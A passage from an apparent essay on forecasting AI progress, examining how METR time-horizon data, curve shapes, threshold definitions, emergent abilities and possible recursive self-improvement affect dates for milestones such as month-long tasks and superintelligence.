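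Small changes to the human results matter just as much. METR considers its human testers a weak baseline because they had little incentive to finish long tasks. Their fitted success rate on 16-hour tasks was 22%. If better-motivated testers would have reached 50%, Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon falls to 36 minutes, slightly below the OpenAI model's 39.

The post's forecasts for when AI will beat people at tasks of every length change much less. The date is September 2026 with the measured baseline, December 2026 with the 50% baseline, and April 2027 if people would have managed 80%. But these dates come from hyperbolas fitted to a few models. They also rely on each model's slope, which METR's test on unseen tasks suggests is too noisy to be worth estimating separately. The comparison with people is more useful for choosing a threshold. A forecaster who requires 50% success on month-long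 tasks may be asking for more than most people could do, and should decide whether that is the intended milestone.

### Models that have outgrown the tasks

By the spring of 2026, the best models were near the top of METR's scale. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March that it was "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" in that range. In a November update, Kinniment and colleagues extended the scale with much longer tasks. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models that reached about a working week on it.

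The top of the new scale therefore depends on how well METR can estimate the length of tasks that take people days or weeks. Independent errors partly cancel out across many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate does not. Going from one hour in February 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026 takes 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.9 months. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks are twice the real lengths, the true horizon is 20 hours and the doubling time is 4.9 months. The projected wait for month-long tasks then grows from 8 months to 15. About four of the extra seven months come from the lower starting point, and the rest come from the slower trend.

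METR also tested work for which human time is less informative. Newsroom America reports that AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in one task. Comparing AI with people directly avoids having to estimate task lengths, and it gives a clear milestone, when AI judges arguments as well as people do. Forecasting when AI will reach that milestone would still require a scale for the remaining gap and a trend on that scale.

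## Can the data choose between the curves?

People who expect exponential, steepening and levelling-off trends fit their curves to largely the same METR measurements. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four curve shapes to those measurements within one statistical model. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts for one milestone ranged from late 2029 to never.

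### One model, four shapes

METR estimates each AI's time horizon first, then draws a trend line through the estimates as if they were exact. Moss estimated the horizons and the trend together, using an item response model of a kind that exam designers have relied on since the 1960s:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_i(\theta_j - b_i)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that AI $j$ passes task $i$, $\theta_j$ is the AI's ability, and $b_i$ is the task's difficulty. The discrimination $a_i$ is how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. Human time $t_i$ enters through the difficulty, and the release date $d_j$ enters through the ability:

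$$b_i = c + k\log t_i + \text{error}, \qquad \theta_j = f(d_j) + \text{error}$$

The error terms allow two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and two AIs released on the same day to differ in ability. The task errors were large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and at two standard deviations the factor is about 23.

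The four versions differ only in $f$. Ability is linear in log human time, so a linear $f$ means exponential growth in hours. A quadratic $f$ steepens, a power law can steepen or slow depending on its exponent, and a saturating $f$ approaches a ceiling.

Moss saw little curvature in the relation between difficulty and log human time. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted a similar model to several benchmarks and also found a straight line. However, Nguyen and Fithian found their flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

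To compare the shapes, Moss scored how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The total scores differed by at most about 6 points on a log scale. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.067 for all four. (Always answering 50% would score 0.25.)

This test should produce a near-tie. When it leaves out one result, it keeps the same AI's results on all the other tasks, and these determine the AI's ability almost regardless of $f$. The error term then absorbs any gap between that ability and the curve. Epoch AI's cross-validation penalizes a wrong shape more because each curve has to predict later models.

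### Nearby and distant thresholds

The table gives Moss's average dates for reaching two thresholds at 50% success, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Moss chose 125 years as a possible requirement for the AI Futures Model's automated coder.

| Shape of the log horizon | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
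| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic dates are 10 months apart at the one-month threshold and 31 months apart at the 125-year threshold. Going from one threshold to the other takes about 10.6 doublings. Those doublings take 46 months on the linear curve, at about 4.3 months each, and 25 months on the quadratic curve, where each doubling is faster than the last.

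An error in the slope also causes a larger forecast error the further the trend is extended. *BRIDGE* found a doubling time of about six months, and at that rate the same 10.6 doublings would take 63 months.

The saturating curve levels off before reaching a one-month horizon in nearly all of Moss's simulations. That forecast has not yet been settled, since the best models had a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026. A forecaster who gives this curve any weight has to report a median date instead of an average, because there is some probability that models never reach a one-month horizon.

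All the intervals are too narrow, as Moss points out, because the model treats METR's human times as exact.

### What the prior contributes

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, the forecaster's probabilities before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable each candidate value makes the data:

$$\text{posterior} \propto \text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}$$

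If every candidate value explains the data equally well, the likelihood is flat and the posterior is the same as the prior. That happened when Moss tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and the estimated date hardly moved from the prior.

The power law from the LessWrong singularity post, $H = C(t_S - t)^{-q}$, shows why the likelihood can be so flat. Its growth rate at time $t$ is $q/(t_S - t)$, so delaying the singularity and raising $q$ in proportion to $t_S - t$ leaves the current doubling time unchanged. Every curve in the next table has a current horizon of five hours and doubling time of 4.3 months.

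| Time until the singularity | $q$ | Horizon two years ago |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.9 | 21 minutes |
| 4 years | 7.7 | 13 minutes |
| 8 years | 15.5 | 9 minutes |
| Never (exponential) | | 6 minutes |

METR's measurements are usually uncertain by a factor of two, which is more than the difference between 13 and 9 minutes, so one measurement from two years ago could not distinguish a singularity in four years from one in eight. The current doubling time is also uncertain. Under the linear shape, Moss's 95% interval is 3.7 to 5.1 months. That range alone means an exponential could have started anywhere from 3 to 11 minutes.

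Moss let AI coding tools choose the priors and did not test how other priors would change the results, reasoning that the data were plentiful. That reasoning is reasonable for the doubling time, which the data determine fairly well, but weaker for the dates of distant thresholds, which depend on curvature that the data barely constrain.

The data do favour some exponents over others. Moss's power law can slow down or steepen depending on its exponent, and the fitted curve steepens. However, the saturating curve, which slows down, fits about as well, so this result is evidence against slowing only among power laws.

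The average date also depends on the forecaster's prior over the shapes. Moving 10 percentage points of belief from the quadratic to the linear shape delays it by one month for the one-month threshold and by three months for the 125-year threshold. An even split between the shapes gives March 2031 for the 125-year threshold, a date that neither curve predicts.

### Whether older models help

Kwa objected in the comments that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that the linear shape and a slightly steepening power law would fit best over the whole period.

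Moss then refitted all four shapes to the combined data from METR's original and enlarged suites. This brought their predictive scores closer together, to within about 3 points. The models released before Claude 3.5 Sonnet also created a visible kink in the trend, which none of the smooth curves followed well. Moss thinks the enlarged suite alone is probably the better basis for a forecast.

Moss's scores did not support Kwa's guess, though as explained above, those scores are not sensitive to the curve's shape. The kink is a better reason for leaving out the old models. A quadratic fitted across a kink can only approximate the bend by curving, and that curvature continues into the forecast. A broken line can change slope at the kink and stay straight afterward.

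Korenblit, a data science student, later fitted the broken line, which Moss had skipped because it takes so long to compute. The fitted line breaks in early 2024 and is nearly eight times as steep afterwards. The blend of the two curves that predicted best gave the broken line 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%. Korenblit calls this "a lean, not a clear win".

Korenblit also added the missing model of errors in the human times. Raising the assumed error in researchers' estimates of task length changed little. This fits ErnestScribbler's finding that such errors affect the horizons much more than the doubling time.

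### Which month, and which tasks?

"AI that can do month-long tasks" can mean several thresholds, even after a curve is chosen. For example, a month could be a working month of 167 hours or a calendar month of about 730 hours, which is 4.4 times as long.

Moss's dates only make sense if a month means a calendar month (730 hours) rather than a working month (167 hours). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. If AI horizons doubled every 4.3 months from there, they would reach 167 hours in about September 2027 and 730 hours in about June 2028. Moss's linear date is September 2028, and even the early end of its interval, March 2028, is about six months after the date for a working month.

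A factor of 4.4 is 2.1 doublings, which take about nine months on the linear curve, so the same fit reaches a working month in about December 2027. Confusing the two units shifts the date almost as much as switching from the linear curve to the quadratic.

A forecaster must also choose a success rate, such as 80%, and specify which tasks it applies to, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss distinguishes success on a *typical* task, one of average difficulty for its length, from the average success rate on a *random* task of that length.

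Suppose an AI has a four-hour horizon and the simple success curve $p = h/(h+t)$. It succeeds 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task. A one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder is like a typical 4.7-hour task, and success falls to 46%. A one-hour task that is one standard deviation easier is like a typical 13-minute task, and success rises only to 95%. The extra difficulty lowers success by 34 points, while the reduced difficulty raises it by only 15, so average success on one-hour tasks is below 80%. When success on a typical task is 50%, the losses and gains cancel, and the two definitions agree.

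The next table gives Moss's average dates at 80% success.

| Threshold | Linear | Quadratic | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, typical task | February 2029 | February 2028 | April 2028 |
| One month, random task | October 2030 | January 2029 | June 2029 |
| 125 years, typical task | December 2032 | February 2030 | September 2030 |
| 125 years, random task | August 2034 | December 2030 | September 2031 |

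In Moss's summary, the effect of this choice is no more than about a year. That is roughly right for the steepening curves, where the delay ranges from 10 to 14 months, but on the linear curve it is 20 months at both thresholds. The change in level is similar in each case, but steepening curves make it up sooner because their later doublings are faster.

The random-task dates are also the most disputed part of the analysis. For the newest model in the comparison, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa read Moss's 80% horizons as about 110 minutes on a typical task and 5 minutes on a random one. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss had said that METR's method measures success on typical tasks, but withdrew the claim after METR's researchers explained that the method is closer to the random-task definition.

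Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, built a similar Bayesian model that also used the random-task definition. For leading AI models, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were far shorter. Barry suspects that Moss's model treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. His own model used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. In a March note on modelling choices, METR also found that noise in task lengths makes its published 80% horizons too short, perhaps by 20%.

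If Barry's model is right, the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 would be about 84 minutes, roughly 17 times Moss's figure. The difference is four doublings, or about 17 months on the linear curve. Moss accepts that, for now, the 80% results depend mostly on the prior.

On the same curve, the forecast date for month-long tasks can range from December 2027 (a working month at 50% success) to October 2030 (a calendar month at 80% on random tasks), depending on how the threshold is defined. This 34-month range is more than three times the gap between the linear and quadratic curves at 50%. When a threshold is this close, forecasters who disagree about its date should check whether they define it the same way before they debate which curve to use.

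### What could separate the curves

Moss's data ended in December 2025, so later measurements can test the fits. Both curves in the table start from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025. The exponential doubles every 4.3 months, and the quadratic passes through Moss's two average dates.

| Date | Exponential | Quadratic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 37 hours | 48 hours | 1.3 |
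| May 2027 | 97 hours | 176 hours | 1.8 |
| November 2027 | 250 hours | 730 hours | 2.9 |
| November 2028 | 1,800 hours | 18,500 hours | 10 |

Faisal reports a figure of one working week for the best models in November 2026. That figure lies between the two curves, and METR's usual margin of error covers both. The curves will not differ by a factor of two until about July 2027.

Waiting helps more than testing extra models from the same period. Suppose that $n$ models are spread evenly over $T$ months and each is typically $s$ doublings off the curve. The standard error of a quadratic's curvature is then

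$$\frac{s\sqrt{180/n}}{T^2}$$

The quadratic in the table has a curvature of 0.0026 doublings per month squared. With 15 models over the 33 months from GPT-4 to the end of Moss's data, and $s$ at half a doubling, that curvature is 1.6 standard errors from zero, which is too few to rule out a straight line. Doubling the number of models would raise this to 2.3 standard errors. Adding a year of releases at the same pace instead would raise it to 3.5.

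An extra year of data helps less if METR can't measure the new models as precisely as the old ones. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 3.6 doublings wide, which suggests an $s$ of nearly one doubling. Longer tasks would reduce this error. METR reported in January that the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (3.5 doublings) on its original suite, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. On the enlarged suite, which has 31 such tasks, the interval shrank to 2.1 doublings. Kinniment and colleagues have since added even longer tasks, but to tell the two curves apart in late 2027, METR would need many tasks that take people hundreds of hours.

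*BRIDGE* estimates the lengths of such tasks more cheaply, by inferring human time from which AIs pass them. But it assumes that difficulty keeps rising linearly with the log of human time, so the inferred times would hide any bend beyond 30 hours.

When a forecast is registered in advance, nobody can adjust the curve, the starting point or the threshold afterwards. Cotra registered such a forecast on 14 January 2026, with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, and on 5 March called it much too conservative. A forecast like this can show that progress was faster than expected, but with only one target date it can't show whether growth was steepening.

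Moss's intervals can serve as registered forecasts too. If the horizon reached 730 hours before March 2028, that would be earlier than the linear curve's interval allows. If it were still below 730 hours after October 2028, the quadratic curve's interval would have been missed. An early crossing would not show that the trend is steepening, because a plain exponential could also produce one. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports, the horizon would reach 730 hours in February 2028. To distinguish a faster exponential from a steepening trend, forecasters would need to register predicted horizons for several dates, so that METR's results could show whether the doubling time was still shrinking.

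## What a trend fitted before a phase transition can date

Extending any of these curves to a threshold assumes that no phase transition comes first. In physics, a phase transition is a sudden change in a substance at a critical point, such as water boiling. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* uses this as an analogy for abilities that language models seem to gain all at once.

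People use "phase transition" for three different events in AI. A test score can jump because of how the test awards marks, even though the model is improving gradually. A model can suddenly gain a new ability. Or the pace of progress can change because AI has started to speed up AI research. How far a forecaster can extend an old trend depends on which of these lies ahead.

### Jumps made by the scoring rule

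Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake spoils the result. If an AI gets each step right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability $p^{20}$. Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts its success rate from 12% to 82%. In the next table, the AI's error rate halves every year.

| Year | Error rate per step | Average mistakes in 20 steps | Chance of no mistakes |
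|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 1 | 36% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 60% |

A forecaster who tracked only the success rate, in the last column, would see almost no progress for a year and then a breakthrough. The error rate makes that breakthrough predictable from the start, since the success rate passes 50% when the error rate falls to 3.4%, which takes about three and a half years.

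Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that this effect explains many reported jumps. When they tested models from the GPT-3 family on arithmetic problems with four- or five-digit answers, the share of exactly correct answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same answers by how many digits needed correcting, the improvement was smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on the BIG-Bench benchmark appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

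The time horizon largely avoids this problem because it doesn't fix the length of the task. If each step carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake, the number of steps an AI has a 50% chance of completing is about 0.69 divided by that risk. Halving the risk doubles the horizon, so the steady progress in the table becomes an exponential trend.

This kind of jump is therefore the easiest to forecast across, if the forecaster can measure something finer than success or failure. The formula is only approximate. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not really independent, and an AI that fixes its own mistakes would do better than $p^{20}$. The jump can matter in practice even if it comes from the scoring rule, since a program with one fatal bug may be as useless as one with eight.

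### Sudden gains in ability

Some jumps remain when researchers change the scoring rule. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams at different stages of training. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability given to the right answer all began to improve sharply once prediction loss fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports breaks that a pass mark could not have produced, since they appear simultaneously in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

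Chance partly determines when such a jump happens. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in their training data. The models varied in size and random starting values. Below a minimum size, none learned to handle the longer numbers. Above it, models of the same size often fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

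A forecaster who sees only one training run at each size could therefore mistake a lucky run for a threshold that every model of that size would cross. The forecaster can instead extrapolate the trend in the probability of success, but estimating that probability takes many runs, and frontier developers can't afford to train the same large model dozens of times.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a cause of some of these jumps. Across ten training runs at each of five model sizes, the same ability appeared at different points in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models. It appeared when the model learned an attention pattern, meaning which earlier words to use when predicting the next one. When the researchers copied the new patterns into a version of the model saved just before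 the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

Prediction loss could help date these gains if each ability always appeared at the same loss. In a toy task, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that models of every size gained a particular ability at about the same loss, although the larger ones reached that loss with less training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on a more general version of this result, that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they trained on the same data. As with OpenAI's loss figures, though, forecasters usually don't learn the loss at which an ability appears until some model reaches it.

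Extrapolating from weaker models often fails to provide that number. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found only 18 (39%) where scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, got worse, moved up and down, or showed no clear trend.

Finetuning can give some advance warning of a new ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) finetuned weak models on a task, which made the ability appear in smaller models than usual. By varying the amount of finetuning, they could sometimes predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability without finetuning. If developers increased training compute fourfold a year, this would give about a year's notice.

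The other method is to look for a precursor inside the model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings but different random starting values. Each eventually learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. This ability depends on a simpler component, which formed a median of 975 training steps earlier, about 15% of the training run. The best alarm based on loss gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then applied the forecasting rule, without changing it, to 20 new runs with a different model or language, and it predicted the right interval in 19 of them.

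Howe also designed a language in which the component was useful for something else. The component then formed in all ten runs where the full ability was impossible, so every alarm was false. Also requiring a sign from the model's behaviour removed the false alarms. The method works only if researchers already know which ability to expect and how it develops, and no one knows this for an ability such as running a company.

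Sudden gains are much less of a problem for an indicator that averages over many tasks. If hundreds of abilities each appear abruptly but at different times, their average can still rise smoothly, so the time horizon and ECI could follow steady trends. Those trends remain useful for milestones that need many abilities, but a milestone that depends on one missing ability could come much earlier or later than the average suggests.

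### A change in the law of growth

The largest possible break would come from AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how this could turn exponential growth into hyperbolic growth.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI's help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI training methods, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which researchers improve it, and $C$ the capability of AI. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ caused by a 1% change in $X$. With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress in methods keeps speeding up if

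$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term reflects how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The product is the feedback loop in which better methods produce more capable AI, and that AI finds better methods faster. If the total is below 1, progress slows unless companies keep adding people or computing power.

Using rough estimates from existing data, Cunningham and colleagues find that the condition holds if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over 10 points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold increase, while the condition requires about a fourfold one. They conclude that AI progress was not yet speeding itself up in this sense in September 2026, but that the effect was getting stronger.

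The break might not be visible in a capability trend when it happens. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for an epidemic:

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next model, and $\sigma$ is how fast research gets harder. Above 1, a small extra gain leads to larger gains in later models. Below 1, its effect fades.

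When $R is just above 1, gains grow slowly. Suppose $R$ is 1.1, a gain takes six months to feed back into research, and without feedback it would lose about 63% of its effect in a year. In Burtsev's equations, the gain then grows by only about 7% a year, which would be hard to detect in a noisy benchmark. Fast progress doesn't prove that $R$ is above 1, because a company can also speed up by buying more computers. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is therefore not enough to show that growth has become self-sustaining.

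### Dating the trigger and the milestone

Call the capability level at which the pace changes the *trigger*. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, the trigger is 10 points away and the milestone is 30 points away. A straight line reaches the trigger in 8 months and the milestone in 2 years. If the pace triples at the trigger, the remaining 20 points take just over 5 months, and the milestone arrives after 1.1 years. In general, the wait for a milestone $M$ points away is

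$$\frac{K}{v} + \frac{M - K}{m\,v}$$

where $K$ is the distance to the trigger, $v$ is the present pace and $m$ is the factor by which the pace changes. The table applies this to several values of $m$, and adds a saturating curve that starts at the same pace but levels off 25 points above the present.

| Trend before the trigger | Pace after the trigger | Months to the trigger | Months to the milestone |
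|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Unchanged | 8 | 24 |
| Straight line | Three times as fast | 8 | 13 |
| Straight line | Ten times as fast | 8 | 10 |
| Straight line | Half as fast | 8 | 40 |
| Saturating, ceiling at 25 points | Same curve | 10 | never |

The case for fitting only data from before the transition is that they come from a single process, in which people do most of the research. A straight line or saturating curve can be fitted to those data without a theory of how AI will change research. Either fit can still date the trigger, and in the example the two dates differ by only two months.

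The saturating curve could even describe that process correctly. Human researchers might run out of ideas before the milestone, and AI might then find ways past the ceiling. In that case, the fitted curve would date the trigger correctly but wrongly imply that the milestone never arrives.

The argument against dating the milestone from the old trend is that $m$ can't be estimated from the old pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same criticism of trend extrapolation in general, which assumes continuity and can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. The old trend gives only the earliest possible date for the milestone. However large $m$ is, the index has to pass the trigger first, so the milestone is at least 8 months away.

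Even dating the trigger requires a clean separation between the periods before and after it. If AI's help with research grows gradually, recent data already include some of the change. For example, if AI began speeding up Anthropic's research in late 2025, a trend fitted through 2026 mixes both periods. Burtsev also warns that the change need not come at any particular level of capability. Two companies with equally good models could reach the trigger at different times because one is quicker to turn AI's suggestions into better models.

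Forecasters who expect a phase transition usually model the period after it separately. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from METR's trend to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. It then uses *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, to forecast when AI will match the best human researchers. A further stage covers progress from there to superintelligence. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and simulates how much faster research would go after that.

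These models use assumptions in place of the missing data, and their results vary widely. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would do so within three. Even if the automated coder's exact date were known, his forecast would leave a 40% chance that superintelligence would take more than three years to follow.

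However, some factors that determine the later pace can be measured in advance. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research taste and expresses the result as a multiplier on computing power. Since GPT-5.2, that multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, compared with every 15.7 points before. At 15 ECI points a year, the doubling time fell from about a year to under four months. Putting the new rate into the AI Futures Model moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028 and raised the chance of reaching it before 2030 from 46% to 69%.

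This is a better basis for forecasting the later period than extending the old capability trend. But it still relies on a trend measured before the transition, this time in research taste, and the new rate comes from few models. The 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, or about two and a half to seven months.

The milestone must also be one that faster AI research would bring closer. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could improve rapidly at optimising AI systems without improving as fast at other economically valuable work. In that case $m$ could be 3 for a milestone in AI research and close to 1 for a milestone in other work, such as running a hospital.

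### An indicator that moves before the change

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky compares forecasting transformative AI (AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future) to watching a pan of water heat up. If the water has warmed from 70°F to 150°F and is still warming, an observer can work out when it will reach 212°F and boil. Counting bubbles would not help to predict this, because water at 150°F shows no sign of bubbling.

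The advice is to track a quantity that changes steadily before the event, rather than the event's visible effects. In January 2020, COVID-19 case counts were growing exponentially though hospitals were not yet overflowing, and some people correctly extrapolated from those counts. Karnofsky doubts that the "impressiveness" of AI could be such a quantity, because AI researchers disagree about which results are impressive and AI doesn't gain abilities in the order that people do. For example, computers beat the best human chess players long before they could reliably tell photos of cats from photos of dogs.

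The analogy also shows the limit of such a forecast, because the temperature trend can date the start of boiling but nothing after it. If water at 150°F warms by 10 degrees a minute, it will start to boil in about six minutes. The same straight line predicts 300°F nine minutes later, but water in an open pan stays at 212°F until it has boiled away.

We know water's boiling point from repeated observation, but AI forecasters have to estimate the critical value as well as the trend. Erdil recounts that in 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil put the human brain's computing power at about $10^{16}$ operations a second, extended the trend in computer performance, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. The roboticist Hans Moravec also compared computers with the brain. In 1988 he forecast human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he forecast it in 2040. Although the trend in computing power was unusually steady,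 forecasts based on it were decades apart.

The 15% condition of Cunningham and colleagues is a newer attempt to calculate the threshold for a phase transition. The indicator to compare with it is the gain in research productivity per ECI point, now about 9%. They publish no rate of increase for this gain, so the condition doesn't yet give a date. If the gain rose by 2 percentage points a year, it would reach 15% in three years, and at 6 points a year it would take one.

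The threshold at which progress sustains itself may also move. *TasteVal* applies a similar model and finds that progress can sustain itself under a wide range of budgets if AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress never sustains itself once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A company could therefore cross the threshold by reorganising its research, without improving its models.

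### Counting past transitions in economic growth

A forecaster could also ask how long earlier periods of steady growth lasted. Metaculus' *Phase Transitions and AGI*, an essay by Erdil for a forecasting contest, starts from the economist Robin Hanson's history of the world economy. In Hanson's account, output doubled about every 100,000 years under foraging, about every 1,000 years under farming, and about every 10 years since industrialisation. Each transition took less time than one doubling in the period before it.

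The three periods differ enormously in years but much less in doublings. Foraging lasted 8.9 doublings and farming lasted 7.5, while the industrial period has lasted about 10 so far. Erdil assumed that the number of doublings in a period follows an exponential distribution with an unknown rate, started from a standard uninformative prior, and updated it on these figures. Erdil used simulation, but the chance that the present period ends within $d$ more doublings also has a simple formula:

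$$1 - \left(\frac{26.4}{26.4 + d}\right)^2$$

The 26.4 is the sum of 8.9, 7.5 and 10, and the exponent is 2 because two periods are complete. The formula gives a 14% chance of a transition within two more doublings, which would take about 40 years at the 20-year doubling time Erdil uses for the present economy. Its median is nearly 11 doublings. A simpler calculation in the essay assumes a constant 10% chance of a transition per doubling and has a median of about 7 doublings, or 140 years.

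Erdil treated this as a starting point, to be updated with evidence about AI. Moving the median to two doublings would require evidence about six times as likely if a transition were that close as if it were not. Erdil thought AI progress at the time was much weaker evidence than that. Erdil estimated a 65% chance that AI would cause the next transition, given that one came within about a century.

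The essay also argues that steady growth today is poor evidence against a transition later this century. Signs of past transitions appeared less than half a doubling time in advance. If that pattern holds, signs of the next one would appear in the world economy less than a decade ahead.

One reader objected that two past transitions are too few to support any of this. Calling them "phases" suggests a common law, but farming and industry may have begun for unrelated reasons. With so few cases, the formula's 90% interval for the next transition runs from 0.7 to 92 doublings, or about 14 to 1,800 years. Lindy's law, the rule of thumb from *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, uses only the length of the present period and gives a 17% chance of a change within two doublings. Adding the two earlier periods lowers that only to 14%.

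Erdil agreed that the evidence was scant but replied that every forecast needs some model. Erdil considered the assumption that present growth will continue forever a worse model, because growth rates have changed so much over thousands of years. The essay was meant as a corrective to forecasts based only on the details of AI, and the only information it used about the earlier periods was their length in doublings.

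Other readers questioned whether there were separate periods, arguing that a single hyperbolic curve with some random variation could account for the whole history of growth. Britain's economy, for instance, grew by about 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, far faster than other farming societies, before it reached about 2%. After seeing these figures, Erdil accepted that the picture was less clear than the essay had assumed. If the single curve is right, there are no completed periods to count, and the industrial revolution continued a steepening trend that a forecaster could have fitted beforehand.
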